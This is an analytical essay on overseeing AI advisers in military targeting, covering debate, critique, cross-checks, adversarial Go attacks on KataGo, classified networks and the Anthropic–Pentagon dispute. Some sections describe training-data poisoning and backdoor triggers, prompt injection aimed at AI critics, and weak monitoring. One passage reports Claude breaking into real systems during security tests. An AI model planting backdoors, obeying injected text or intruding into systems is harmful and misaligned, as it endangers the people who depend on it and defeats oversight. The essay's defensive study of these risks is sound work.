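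An incoming missile may leave no time for human review. Before the war, the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile aimed at the United States, a scenario in which the time to decide is measured in minutes and seconds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Iran launched 500 ballistic missiles and more than 2,000 drones early in the war, so defenders repeatedly faced a version of this problem. People can set limits for automated defences in advance, but when each missile arrives they depend on oversight done before the war.

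The table compares three oversight methods on staffing and delay, using assumptions from the river crossing and the artillery-style gates. A debate takes the judge 20 minutes, and checking one objection takes four minutes. Two advisers disagree on 18% of targets, and a human spends 15 minutes on each disagreement.

| Method | Judges on duty for 1,000 targets a day | Human time before a strike |
|---|---|---|
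| Debate on every target | 14 | 20 minutes |
| Critique, with one objection to check per target | 3 | 4 minutes |
| Cross-check between two advisers | 2 | None if they agree, 15 minutes if they don't |

A large headquarters could staff any of these. Only the critique would reliably fit into the eight minutes available for the launcher, and only if the critic raised no more than one or two objections. Against an incoming missile, a cross-check could work when the advisers agreed, but defenders would need a rule for cases where the advisers disagreed.

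Moving targets also make the adviser's work harder. Staffs can prepare files on buildings over years, but they may have to rely on computer vision to spot a launcher on live video. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. Human checks may therefore be most valuable for moving targets, even though these leave the least time for checking.

### How people judge AI advice in a hurry

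A debate short enough for a busy headquarters may not help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer about a long text they hadn't read in full. The arguments didn't make them more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team added a round of counterarguments, but people were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

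Both results compare judges who were given arguments with judges who were given none, so they don't show how much harm haste does. The format may also matter more than the length. Khan and colleagues' judges reached 88% accuracy on questions about stories they hadn't read, but they had verified quotations to rely on.

There is little direct evidence on how a deadline changes people's response to AI advice, but some recent experiments are indirectly relevant. An officer who can't check a target in time should be willing to say "I don't know" and hold the target back. In one study of 863 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice made people about 30 percentage points less likely to withhold judgment, and their accuracy fell by about 17 points. When more was at stake, accuracy fell by only about 11 points, but people were no more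 willing to withhold judgment.

Asking the AI to explain itself could make review worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow more of the AI's predictions, and much of the increase came from wrong predictions. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down considerably. In a headquarters, explanations like these could use up the time for review without improving the decision.

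Longer deliberation doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) took longer when the stakes were higher, yet deferred more to wrong advice, though this was only a trend. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also grew more confident in wrong answers after twenty minutes of research. Fifteen minutes per target would help most if officers spent it on evidence that didn't come from the adviser, such as a new photograph.

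### What might have caught the error at Minab

An officer who saw the soccer pitch and painted walls at Minab would not have needed superhuman judgment to recognise a probable school, or at least to ask for another check. The difficulty was getting that information to someone who would act on it.

If the intelligence was outdated, as reported, two debaters who had only the old database entry might have agreed that the building was military and argued about which weapon to use. Separate advisers relying on the same entry could have passed a cross-check because their errors were correlated. A debater with recent satellite images or the school's website could have raised a decisive objection, and the judge could have confirmed it at a glance. Access to this evidence would have mattered more than the choice between debate and critique.

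A critic told to check the age of every source might have objected without knowing that the building was a school, since it would only have had to report that nobody had confirmed the building's use for years. Many other files may have been just as old, in which case the objection alone would not have helped much in identifying the wrong targets. But if, say, 300 of the 1,000 files were out of date, ten analysts splitting the work could have checked those 300 in seven and a half hours, at 15 minutes per file.

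Palantir has since added a similar feature to Maven. According to a person familiar with the work, it reviews the intelligence behind a target a second time, checks for reasons to disqualify the target, and has caught some anomalies. That is promising, but an army would also need to know how many errors the feature misses and how many sound targets it flags.

The UN mission's account suggests a harder case. If US forces acted on a report that a senior commander was in the building, that report may have been recent enough to pass a check on the age of sources. The critic would also have had to check what the building was and who else was inside.

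If CNN's account is right and commanders bypassed the warnings they already had, they could have bypassed an AI critic too. This is a more serious problem for all these methods. Debate and critique can improve the judgment of someone who wants to know whether a target is wrong, but they can't make a commander check. An army could set its software to block any target with old intelligence until a named officer confirms what the building is now used for. Commanders would still need a way to override the block in an emergency, but each override would leave a record.

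The army would also have to tell staff exactly what the critic doesn't check. Some staff reportedly assumed Maven would catch stale information, and a critic that catches some of it could make them even less careful about the rest.

### Faster oversight or a slower campaign

The commentary in War on the Rocks argues that Western armies can't exploit AI's speed with their present form of review, so they should redesign it. AI could act as a permanent red team, testing every proposed target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Allied governments would agree in advance which judgments humans must still make. In British doctrine, for example, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser whether it would be wise.

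The commentary's example is an enemy commander who is about to leave a compound but is also involved in secret ceasefire talks. A strike might be lawful and still wreck the talks. An AI could remind the human of the talks within seconds, but the human would still have to decide whether protecting them is worth letting the enemy commander escape. The commentary also acknowledges a "triage trap", in which AI decides which options a commander sees, and warns that questioning the AI could use up the time it saves.

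The case for this redesign is strongest where delay is dangerous, because an officer with eight minutes can't read even one file thoroughly, while a critic can quickly read a thousand. But commanders choose much of the campaign's overall pace. Mosley told the BBC that the pace increased because of Maven's efficiency, but the same efficiency could have given staff more time for each target.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has asked whether a thousand targets are the right ones. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, and by July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces in November. This weakens the argument that the military had no time to check fixed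 targets, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

Speed on the first day was meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Iranian attacks killed American troops, and a launcher left alone for a day may fire. That risk justifies deciding quickly about the launcher, but not about every building on the target list. A sensible headquarters would sort targets by how long they can wait, fully review the fixed ones before the war, and use its fastest checks only for those that might move or fire.

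It would also need to find out how often its decisions were right. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Cohen reports that as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a strike like the one on Minab. One US official said the internal investigation was meant to replace it. But even a thorough investigation of one strike can't show how many of the other 13,000 targets were mistakes, and commanders need that estimate before deciding how quickly to approve the next list.

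## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents, and what an enemy can do to advice

Even with a careful count of an AI adviser's past mistakes, a commander can predict little about how it will perform once an enemy starts looking for its weaknesses. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where researchers trained an otherwise weak player to beat a program that normally outplays the best humans.

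### How a poor player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned the game mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and had access to the copy's choice of move in any position but not to its inner workings.

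The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early, which worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. A simple hand-written rule stopped the trick, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games it played. But the researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a better trick. The new attacker built a small group of stones, let KataGo surround them, and then surrounded KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo had many chances to save the ring but didn't take them.

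This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. Searching more positions helped KataGo only a little. When it examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

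The attacker loses to amateurs. People can learn its trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start in a match against KataGo in July 2026 and won 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had asked for the stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

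### Three repairs that did not hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the ring attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then retrained the attacker, and the new version won 56% of games against the KataGo of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

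The researchers tried two repairs of their own. First, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final attacker still won 42% of games, again at 65,536 positions per move. Second, they built a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. It played about as well as top humans, but lost 78% of games to an attacker retrained against it.

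Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. A human who understands one version can defend against the others about as easily, but the programs seem to have learned each version separately. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, have since combined both types of network, which cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But that estimate comes from 24 recorded games by the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues' repairs also did well against old attacks, so the combined network still needs to be tested against a new attacker trained to beat it.

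### Average skill and chosen positions

A program's average skill depends on how often each kind of position comes up. Rings like these are rare when KataGo plays itself, so misjudging them hardly affected its average skill, but the attacker made them come up in nearly every game.

The same can happen to a military adviser. Let *p* be the share of its plans that are good in ordinary situations, *b* the share that are good in its blind spot, and *e* the share of decisions in which the enemy manages to put it there. The share of good plans in war is then

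(1 − *e*)*p* + *eb*.

Suppose *p* is 97% and *b* is 3%. If the blind spot comes up by chance in one situation out of 10,000, it has no noticeable effect on the average. An army that tested the adviser on 3,000 randomly chosen situations would have a 26% chance of encountering it. But if the enemy can create the blind spot in a fifth of decisions, the share of good plans falls to 78%. The enemy would also choose to create it in the decisions that matter most.

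Unfamiliar situations also make an adviser less reliable, but they arise whether or not anyone intends them. An enemy who knows the adviser's blind spot can exploit it repeatedly until the army notices.

Attacks like this would be harder in war than in Go in some respects and easier in others. The attacker could practise without limit against an exact copy of KataGo, whereas an enemy will rarely have a copy of the army's adviser or be able to try a deception thousands of times. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But a Go player can choose from only a few hundred moves at a time, while an enemy in war has many more ways to mislead. If the adviser is based on a commercial model, an enemy might also practise against that model, much as Pelrine learned the trick from games against one program and used it to beat another, Leela Zero.

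There is little military evidence. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), researchers trained an AI to command one side in a battle simulated with the computer game StarCraft II. Small changes to the information it received could make it choose worse actions and lose. So the danger isn't confined to Go, but we can't infer much from a video game about how often such an attack would work on a real headquarters.

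### Poisoned training data

An enemy could also act years before the battle by planting documents that developers later use to train the adviser. These documents could create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the enemy wants. Ordinary exercises wouldn't reveal the backdoor because they wouldn't contain the trigger, so accurate advice in peacetime wouldn't show that the adviser would be reliable in war.

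Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of different sizes to see how much poison this takes. Planting 250 documents made models of every size write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model needed no more poison than the smallest, although it trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

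An attack that made an adviser produce gibberish would leave the commander without its help at a bad moment, but the commander would notice. A subtly bad plan would be more dangerous, but getting the adviser to produce one seems harder. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result doesn't prove that anyone could plant complex behaviour in a leading model, which would also be much larger than the models tested.

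*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested triggers for more complex behaviour in AI agents that had gone through the usual later stages of training. When poison made up 0.1% of the original training data, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. At the two lower rates tested, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Even the lowest rate was about three times the share of poison that was enough to make Souly's largest model produce gibberish. Each result comes from a single training run, so a repeat could easily give different figures.

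This shouldn't reassure armies much, because they will probably train a commercial model further on their own, much smaller, collections of documents. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in this later training. In those tests, the trigger made a model obey harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. An army can, however, check a small collection far more thoroughly than a developer can check the internet.

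### What the methods assume about the enemy

Debate rewards each AI for exposing the other's errors, but that doesn't help if both have the same blind spot. If two copies of KataGo had debated who was winning just before the ring was captured, both would probably have rated KataGo as far ahead. One could have argued the opposite to win the debate, but it would have had no reason to mention the ring. The much weaker attacker could have identified the threat to it, because it had trained to find that mistake.

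This suggests that a good critic needn't be as capable as the adviser overall. A human judge could also be more useful by intervening selectively. An amateur who reviewed all of KataGo's moves would make it play far worse, but one who stepped in only when a ring was in danger could have saved most of those games. Once an army knows about a blind spot, a junior officer or a simple rule may be able to guard against it. A simple rule stopped the first attacker, although it didn't stop the ring attack.

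An enemy can also target the AI critics and judges. A critic that reads intercepted messages might come across text written to influence it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests AI agents against planted instructions of this kind, rewriting them until they get past whatever defence is in place. Filters that look for suspicious text are at a disadvantage because the attacker can always adapt to the latest filter. The strongest defences in those tests instead restricted where the inputs to an agent's actions could come from. A headquarters could similarly let a critic read an intercepted message as evidence, but never let it determine which reports the critic checks. One compromised AI might also mislead the rest, a problem listed in *AI Forge*, a research agenda from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

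When a human judges the advice, an enemy may be able to do harm even with unconvincing deceptions. A few clumsy fakes, planted for the staff to find, could persuade a commander to stop trusting an adviser whose plans are nearly always good. Checking the fakes would also take up the commander's time.

### Sixty tanks in the north

Suppose the division has crossed the river and must now hold the far bank. The enemy could attack from the north or the south, and the commander has only one armoured reserve. Drone pictures show sixty tanks gathering in the north, and there is heavy radio traffic around them. The adviser recommends sending the reserve north. In fact, fifty of the tanks are inflatable decoys, and the main attack will come from the south.

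Each method could expose the deception or make the commander more confident in it:

| Method | How it could expose the feint | How it could endorse the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The second adviser asks why sixty tanks have no fuel lorries | Both advisers take the tanks to be real and argue about where to meet them |
| Decomposition | The staff must confirm separately that the objects are tanks | The staff correctly confirm the number of objects, their position and the radio traffic |
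| Critique | The critic compares the pictures with heat images | The critic has only the adviser's pictures and finds no fault |
| Cross-check | An adviser using other sensors expects an attack from the south | Three advisers use the same pictures and agree |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | The adviser trained on exercises with convincing decoys | Officers in the exercises rewarded plans that met the visible threat |

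Debate may do badly here even if the second adviser argues for the south. The pictures and radio traffic are genuine, and the commander can verify both. Judges in the detective-story debates did best when they concentrated on physical evidence, but none of that evidence had been planted. Here the same habit would lead the commander north, unless the second adviser thought to ask about something missing, such as the fuel lorries.

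Decomposition is more likely to work if the staff separate what a sensor recorded from what it means. The drone did photograph sixty tank-shaped objects, but the claim that there are sixty tanks in the north is false, and an officer who has to sign that claim may ask for a closer look.

How much the pictures are worth depends on how often the enemy uses decoys. Suppose attacks from the north and the south are equally likely to begin with. A drone will see massed tanks in the north 90% of the time if the main attack is coming from there, and 10% of the time if it is coming from the south and the enemy isn't using decoys. The pictures then make a northern attack 90% likely. But if the enemy sets up decoys before half of its southern attacks, and these produce the same pictures 90% of the time, the odds of a northern attack are only

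0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1.8,

or a probability of 64%. If the enemy always uses decoys before attacking from the south, the pictures tell the commander nothing. No peacetime test of the drone or the adviser would give the right figure, because it depends on what the enemy chooses to do.

### Making deception more expensive

Commanders could respond by using overseers that don't share sensors, training data or origins, so that the enemy has to fool all of them. Suppose a heat sensor detects many warm engines in the north in 80% of northern attacks and 20% of southern ones, with or without decoys. If it doesn't detect many, the chance of a northern attack falls from 64% to 31%, and the commander has a good reason to hold the reserve back. The enemy could put heaters in the decoys, but that takes more equipment and soldiers, and gives the staff more chances to notice something wrong.

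The Go results partly support this reply. Without retraining, the attacker that won 97% of games against KataGo won only 6.1% against Leela Zero, 3.5% against ELF OpenGo (another superhuman program) and 2.5% against the transformer program. So an attack designed for one system may usually fail against another, at least at first. Repairs also made attacks harder. After the nine rounds of training, one new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096.

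But a cross-check would probably give less protection than those win rates suggest. The attacker had learned to steer KataGo into forming a ring, and other programs prefer different moves, so they may have formed fewer rings. In a cross-check, the second program would have to judge the ring that KataGo had already formed. The transformer program misjudged such positions even on a small board, and people using the trick beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other programs. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shared weakness comes from learning by self-play, which would be another reason not to rely on buying advisers from different companies.

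Different sensors therefore seem a better investment than different brands of AI, although none of these experiments tested sensors. A human scout who walks up to a tank and touches it shares almost none of a drone camera's weaknesses. But the scout may take six hours to report, so a headquarters would have to decide before the battle which reports are worth that delay.

An army could also train an AI to attack its own adviser. The AI would control the enemy side in a simulator against a frozen copy of the adviser, and the army would reward it only for making the adviser fail. Officers would then look through the failures for ones a real enemy could cause. This would probably reveal far more than testing the adviser on ordinary exercises. People, many of them professionals, had used KataGo for about three years, and apparently none had exploited the ring before a program searched for it.

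It would take a lot of computing, and it would not be final. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing KataGo against them. A simulator can reveal only the tricks it can represent. If it treats every tank-shaped object as a tank, the army's attacker will never discover decoys.

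## Classified networks and evidence the judge may not see

An enemy can't easily fool a source it doesn't know about, so armies hide their best sources even from most of their own officers. This secrecy makes an AI adviser harder to deceive, but it also keeps evidence from the person who has to judge the advice.

A security clearance lets an officer read material up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret, but only if the officer needs it for the job, a rule called need-to-know. The most sensitive material is kept in compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. Intelligence from a tapped telephone line in the enemy's headquarters might have its own compartment, and a general with a Top Secret clearance may not know it exists. Armies also keep material at different levels on separate computer networks and control what passes between them.

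Access lists are short because each added person makes a leak more likely. If forty people know about the telephone line and each has a 1% chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one of them will is 33%. With five people, the chance is about 5%.

### What each method needs to see

Debate worked well when both debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, and could quote from it. But the rules of a classified compartment forbid quoting its contents to a judge who isn't cleared to see them. And if only one debater can see a set of intercepted calls, the other can't contradict a false claim about them.

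Admitting both advisers creates a different problem. Holland and colleagues' result suggests that an adviser can reveal a secret without quoting it. If an adviser has secret reports that the enemy's guns have no shells, it will stop flagging the high ground as a concern, and an attentive reader might guess why.

A critic without access to a plan's secret sources can only object that it couldn't check the claims based on them. If most plans rest partly on such sources, it will raise this objection to good and bad plans alike, and the objection won't help the commander tell them apart. Decomposition works less well when a plan draws on several compartments. Each claim may have an officer cleared to check it, but perhaps nobody is cleared to read all the sources and notice that two of them conflict.

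Training requires past cases that include the evidence behind them. Officers who can't see the evidence that made a strange plan sound will grade it as reckless, and the adviser may learn to avoid such plans. A model trained on secret material might also repeat it, so the army would have to guard the model as closely as the material. The Air Force avoided these difficulties by keeping DASH unclassified, but the operators then had to work with approximate data.

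MeriTalk's *The Pentagon's Push From Lab to Operational AI*, a trade-press survey of the department's IT leaders, found that 37% cited the difficulty of validating models in classified environments as an obstacle and 45% cited the limits of the tools that move data between networks. The survey measures the obstacles people report, not how well anyone validates the models.

### The guns above the widest site

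Suppose the corps headquarters, one level above the division, can read the intercepted calls. Its adviser recommends the widest crossing because, in one call, an enemy officer said the guns on the high ground have no shells and won't get any before noon. The corps is allowed to send the division the plan but not the call. The division's commander sees that enemy guns cover the crossing and thinks there is a 20% chance they won't fire.

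The division's own adviser argues that the guns will destroy the bridge. The corps's adviser knows the answer but can't give it. A careful judge would reject the plan on this evidence, and would be wrong if the call was genuine. Better training or a longer debate wouldn't help, because the judge still wouldn't see the fact that matters.

A commander who could read the call would still have to decide how far to trust it. Suppose a call like this turns up in 80% of cases where the guns have no shells, and in 10% of cases where they do, perhaps because gunners exaggerate shortages to get more supplies. The call then raises the chance that the guns will stay silent from 20% to 67%. But if the enemy has discovered the tap and sometimes stages calls, so that the 10% becomes 40%, the chance rises only to 33%. The people who could say whether 10% or 40% is closer are inside the compartment.

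### Ways around the compartment

The simplest remedy is to add the commander to the access list. That works if someone foresees the need, but approval may not come within forty minutes, and adding every commander who might need the source would make the list very long. A commander who isn't on the list has to rely on a person or system that already has access.

| Remedy | What the commander receives | What the commander takes on trust |
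|---|---|---|
| A cleared deputy judges the full debate | A verdict and a level of confidence | The deputy's judgment |
| An intelligence officer writes a summary | "A reliable source reports that the guns can't fire before noon" | The choice of what to leave out, and the word "reliable" |
| A separate AI in the compartment checks the claim | "Supported" or "not supported" | The checker's accuracy, and the source itself |

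A summary is quick, but the word "reliable" could cover both the 67% case and the 33% case. Adding how many of the source's past reports proved right would help, if the owners of the secret allowed it.

The AI checker mainly guards against an adviser that misreports its evidence. If the adviser does this 5% of the time, and the checker catches 90% of the misreports while wrongly rejecting 2% of accurate reports, a claim that passes has about a 0.5% chance of misreporting its source. But if the source itself is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the adviser's errors, about 10.5% of the claims that pass will still rest on a misreported or mistaken source, compared with 14.5% without the checker.

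A deputy can ask whether anyone has confirmed the shortage in another way, or why the enemy would discuss it on the telephone. The commander may also have worked with the deputy for years. Relying on a deputy is probably the best of the three remedies for a decision as large as the crossing, if the deputy knows the whole plan and isn't one of the people who run the source. Those people may overrate it. But the commander would keep the authority to decide while the deputy did most of the judging.

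Debate could reduce how much classified information has to be released. In the method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that is least demanding for the judge, the judge checks a single step of a long argument. Two advisers inside the compartment might similarly narrow their dispute to one question, such as whether a second source confirms the shortage. The information's owners would then have to release one answer instead of a whole report. This is only a suggestion, since the theorem assumes debaters that always find the false step.

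### What outside reviewers can miss

AI companies also keep secrets, and their reviewers have run into a similar problem. In a review for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They read the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contained examples missing from the public one.

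The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public version could have overestimated it. The reviewers' evidence was also incomplete, because they saw only what Anthropic had put in the internal report.

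Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, after Anthropic had shared much more data. Anthropic could again redact anything non-public, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

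A cleared deputy could give the commander the same kind of notice, saying that the verdict is to reject the plan and that it depends on something the commander may not see. The commander would then know how much of the case rests on trust. The owners of a compartment might refuse to allow even this notice, since it reveals that they have something relevant.

Preparing records for an outside reader can also expose mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. While assembling material for METR, staff found records that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. A compartment that never has to prepare its records for an outsider lacks this kind of check.

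### Commercial models on classified networks

The company that built the adviser is usually an outsider too. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) traces Claude's entry into classified work to a partnership with Palantir in late 2024, which offered the model to intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. A year later, Anthropic said in a legal complaint that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model (the most capable class of AI model) on the Pentagon's classified systems.

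The complaint arose from a contract dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic said publicly that it could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk.

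The Pentagon's case was about who controls a weapon of war. Hegseth said that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for exceptions to the two limits.

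Anthropic replied in an April filing, reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that it could not see or control its deployed models and had no "kill switch". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats most of this as undisputed. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't change or shut down a deployed model. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software that produces them can't block anything. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits, which existed only in the contract.

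On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still feared that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. The judge found no basis for believing that Anthropic would. An appeal against an earlier ruling in the case was still on hold.

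Any army that buys a model has some reason to fear a backdoor, whoever the vendor is. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of people and other models. These tests could easily miss a backdoor. They are also a poor way to evaluate a superhuman adviser, because an answer that differs from a human's might be wrong or might be better.

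Isolating the model protects the Pentagon's secrets and keeps the company out of military decisions, but it also stops the company from observing failures directly. If Claude kept choosing infrared weapons on cloudy days, Anthropic would find out only if the Pentagon told it. Anthropic would then have to train a replacement, and the Pentagon would have to test it. Buhl and colleagues' argument for tolerating rare errors relies on frequent retraining, but an AI adviser on a classified network could make thousands of decisions before its next correction.

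Wei and Shu want the state to keep its own logs, decide which version of a model runs, and be able to return to an old version or switch to another company's model. Their proposal is conceptual and untested. Someone would have to read the logs, but good ones would let an investigator see which sources and model version were used to make a bad plan.

### Who reads the logs

Since the maker can't, that job falls to the Pentagon, which has few people to do it. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published in October 2026, the department reported 378 uses of AI in February. The division that promotes responsible use had filled three of its ten posts, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April, and that the council meant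 to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The armed services and agencies do most of the monitoring themselves, so three people aren't responsible for watching 378 systems. But three of the ten project officials GAO surveyed didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems, perhaps partly because some of the projects were at an early stage. If the users of a system on a closed network don't monitor it, probably nobody does.

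The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing gap and give the council a charter, but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than imperfect alignment. That may be true of a tool whose errors show up every week, but if few people can judge an AI adviser's plans, the army wouldn't know how imperfect its alignment was.

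Even the list of systems may be incomplete. In a 2022 review, GAO noted that the Defense Department's first AI inventory left out classified activities.

Research may provide some help. DARPA's AI Forge agenda, published in June 2026, names scalable oversight as one way to judge AI systems that do science beyond human expertise. It calls for "evidence packages" that identify errors in the AI's work and combine uncertain judgments from people and machines, as well as tests of whether the AI judges are reliable. Battle plans aren't among its examples, but they share the main difficulty that nobody can look up the right answer.

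A separate part of the agenda covers developing secure enclosures that stop an AI agent from leaking material between classification levels. DARPA recognises that checking every action in advance could be too slow. If an adviser consulted sources 2,000 times while planning the crossing and each check took two seconds, the checks would take about 67 minutes. One option in the agenda is to require advance approval only for high-stakes actions, and to monitor or sample the rest afterwards. If 5% of the actions needed approval, the checks would take just over three minutes. Choosing that 5% is difficult because a routine weather report can matter as much as a secret intercept.

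The two goals also conflict, because an evidence package helps a judge only if the judge is allowed to read it, and the enclosure is meant to keep some evidence from people. Researchers could usefully work on both at once by testing how much they can remove from a package before judges start getting the answer wrong.

### What a closed network makes easier

Secrecy also helps oversight. An enemy shut out of a classified network can't practise against the army's adviser the way the attacker practised against KataGo, and it can't easily alter the logs or feed instructions to the critics. But it can still place decoys where the army's own cameras will record them, and a commercial model may have been trained on poisoned documents before it was brought onto the network.

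Armed forces also hold decades of plans and intelligence reports that no AI company has, often with a record of what happened next. An army could show officers the evidence as it stood before an old decision, let them hear a debate, and compare their verdicts with the outcome. It could also give half of the officers the full secret source and the other half a one-line summary, and measure how much less accurate the second group's verdicts are. For a commander, this would be a much better test than having online volunteers judge debates about detective stories.

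The records show outcomes only for plans that someone carried out, and more data won't fill that gap. If commanders have always refused to cross under high ground, the files can't show how often they were right. Some labels will also be wrong. The school at Minab reportedly stayed on the target list through repeated reviews, and an AI judge trained on a file like that would have learned that the target was valid.

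Undiscovered errors like this also distort the scores. Imagine 1,000 old target files, of which 20 are mistakes and the army has discovered only five. A perfect judge would object to all 20, but 15 of those objections would count as false alarms. An army should therefore reinvestigate a random sample of its files before training or testing any judge on them, using people cleared to see everything in the files.
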